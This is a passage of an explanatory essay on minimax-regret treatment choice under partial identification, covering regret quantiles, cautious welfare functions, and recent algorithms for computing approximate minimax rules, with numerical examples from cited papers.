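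Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, analyse such cases for a policymaker who has estimates from other countries. One of their examples uses two studies and measures how much each study's country differs from the policymaker's as a distance. The nearer study is at a distance of 7.5 and has a standard error of 3.9, and the other is at 7.9 and has a standard error of 2.4. The policy's effect may change by up to 2.5 for each unit of distance, so the effect at home could differ from that in the nearer country by almost 19 points.

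One of the minimax-regret rules that they derive uses only the nearer study, even though the second study is almost as close and much more precise. The policymaker adopts the policy for everyone if the nearer study's estimate is above about 18.75, for no one if it is below −18.75, and for a share that rises steadily in between. At an estimate of 5, the share is 63%.

This looks perverse. It happens because the worst state is one in which the policy has no effect in the nearer country and a large effect, good or bad, at home. No estimate from abroad can help in that state, so using the second study cannot lower a policymaker's maximum regret, even if it would improve her decisions in most other states. For the same reason, this problem has infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and they can lead to different choices. At an estimate of 20, the rule above gives the policy to everyone, while another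 minimax-regret rule gives it to 92% of people.

Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest breaking the tie by choosing the rule that randomizes least often. They also compare the rules' worst-case regret at each value of the average estimate, and the same rule usually does better on that too. Some randomizing is unavoidable, though, when the places may differ this much. The other criteria are no better, because every rule is admissible in their problem and maximin has the policymaker keep the status quo whatever the studies find. These results are for normally distributed estimates with known variance, and Dominitz and Manski stress that their own problem has a different structure.

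Stoye found in 2009 that the minimax-regret rule can ignore data in a related way. If a researcher assumes no link between patients with different covariates, the rule chooses each group's treatment using only that group's data. Assuming bounded variation across groups avoids this.

### What the average over samples hides

Expected regret is an average over samples, so a frequent small loss can count the same as a rare large one. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu's squared regret, described earlier, gives more weight to the rare large loss.

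Another possibility is to use a quantile of regret. Dominitz and Manski say this has drawn little attention, and cite a 2023 paper by Manski and Tetenov as the exception. With two treatments the calculation is easy, because in any state the loss is either zero or the full distance from the threshold. The 90th percentile of regret is zero if the rule chooses the worse treatment in fewer than 10% of samples, and the full distance if it does so more often.

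For the sore-throat doctor with 20 cultures, the worst 90th percentile of loss is about 0.17 if she prescribes at 8 or more positives and 0.14 if she prescribes at 7 or more. Average loss ranks the two cut-offs in the same order. But the 90th percentile ignores errors that occur in fewer than 10% of samples. With the cut-off of 8, she makes the wrong decision in about 11% of samples if the true probability is 51%, and that counts as a loss of 0.16. If the true probability is 52%, she makes the wrong decision in just under 10% of samples, and the loss counts as zero.

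A planner can also build caution into the welfare function, so that each additional death matters more when few people survive. In the x-pox case, a Bayesian planner who cares about the logarithm of the survival rate gives treatment b to 70% of people instead of all of them. Manski reports that under minimax regret, a planner who is cautious enough may never give a new treatment to everyone, however good the trial results, if its success rate might be close to zero. Protecting against bad luck in the sample therefore tends to require more splitting of patients between treatments, which doctors who dislike randomizing will not welcome.

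Variation in a method's performance from sample to sample matters more for some decisions than for others. If many hospitals apply a method to their own samples, their combined results will be close to the method's average performance, but a national guideline based on one trial depends on a single sample and could do much better or worse than that average.

### Computation

Even someone who accepts maximum regret as a criterion may be unable to use it. Dominitz and Manski concede that they cannot currently apply it to the heart-attack model, which has 16,000 covariates, and their own latest calculations cover at most four groups of patients.

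Finding a minimax rule is NP-hard in general, so no one knows a method that stays fast on every large problem. Two recent algorithms do well on particular problems by treating the search as a game between the decision maker and Nature. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) has the two sides take turns, each responding as well as possible to the other's average play so far. To find the decision maker's best response, the program treats Nature's past choices as a prior and uses Bayes' rule to pick the better treatment for each possible sample, so it never has to list the possible decision rules.

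One test of the method used a trial with 300 patients on each of two treatments and success-or-failure outcomes, where the number of possible rules has more than 13,000 digits. After 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the program had found a rule with a maximum regret of 0.006939. The known answer is 0.006940, and the shortfall is presumably due to checking only a grid of states. This test was only a check, since choosing the treatment with more successes is optimal when the groups are equal. The method is more useful when the groups are unequal or there are several new treatments. At each step it also gives a limit on how far the current rule is from the best one for the grid.

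Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, start with equal weights on a list of rules. In each round, their program finds the worst state for the weighted mixture and lowers the weights of the rules that do badly in that state. The answer is the average of the weights over all the rounds. They prove how many rounds are enough for any desired accuracy. On a problem like the policymaker's, with one study and a list of 501 cut-offs, the program ran 9,974 rounds in about four minutes. The maximum regret was guaranteed to be within 0.15 of the best possible mixture's, and it came out at 1.5002, against an exact optimum of 1.5 over all rules.

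The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list. Half a billion rules would need only about 32,000 rounds, although the program must score every rule in every round. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of rounds.

They also found a problem with the common shortcut of computing an approximately least favourable prior and then using the best Bayesian rule for it. In their example, this gave the rule "adopt if the estimate is positive", whose maximum regret of 1.744 is 16% above the optimum, even though the prior was accurate to within the stated tolerance.

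Finding the worst state remains the main obstacle for both methods. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues assume that the user can find it, but warn that this should not be taken for granted. Guggenberger and Huang search a grid, which takes exponentially more computation as the number of unknown probabilities grows. With ten yes-or-no covariates and 50 possible values for each group's risk, the number of states has about 1,740 digits.

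An analyst can still check a complicated model in a few hundred states that doctors find worrying. This may be useful, but the largest regret found is only a lower limit on the maximum, because regret may be higher in a state that nobody tried.
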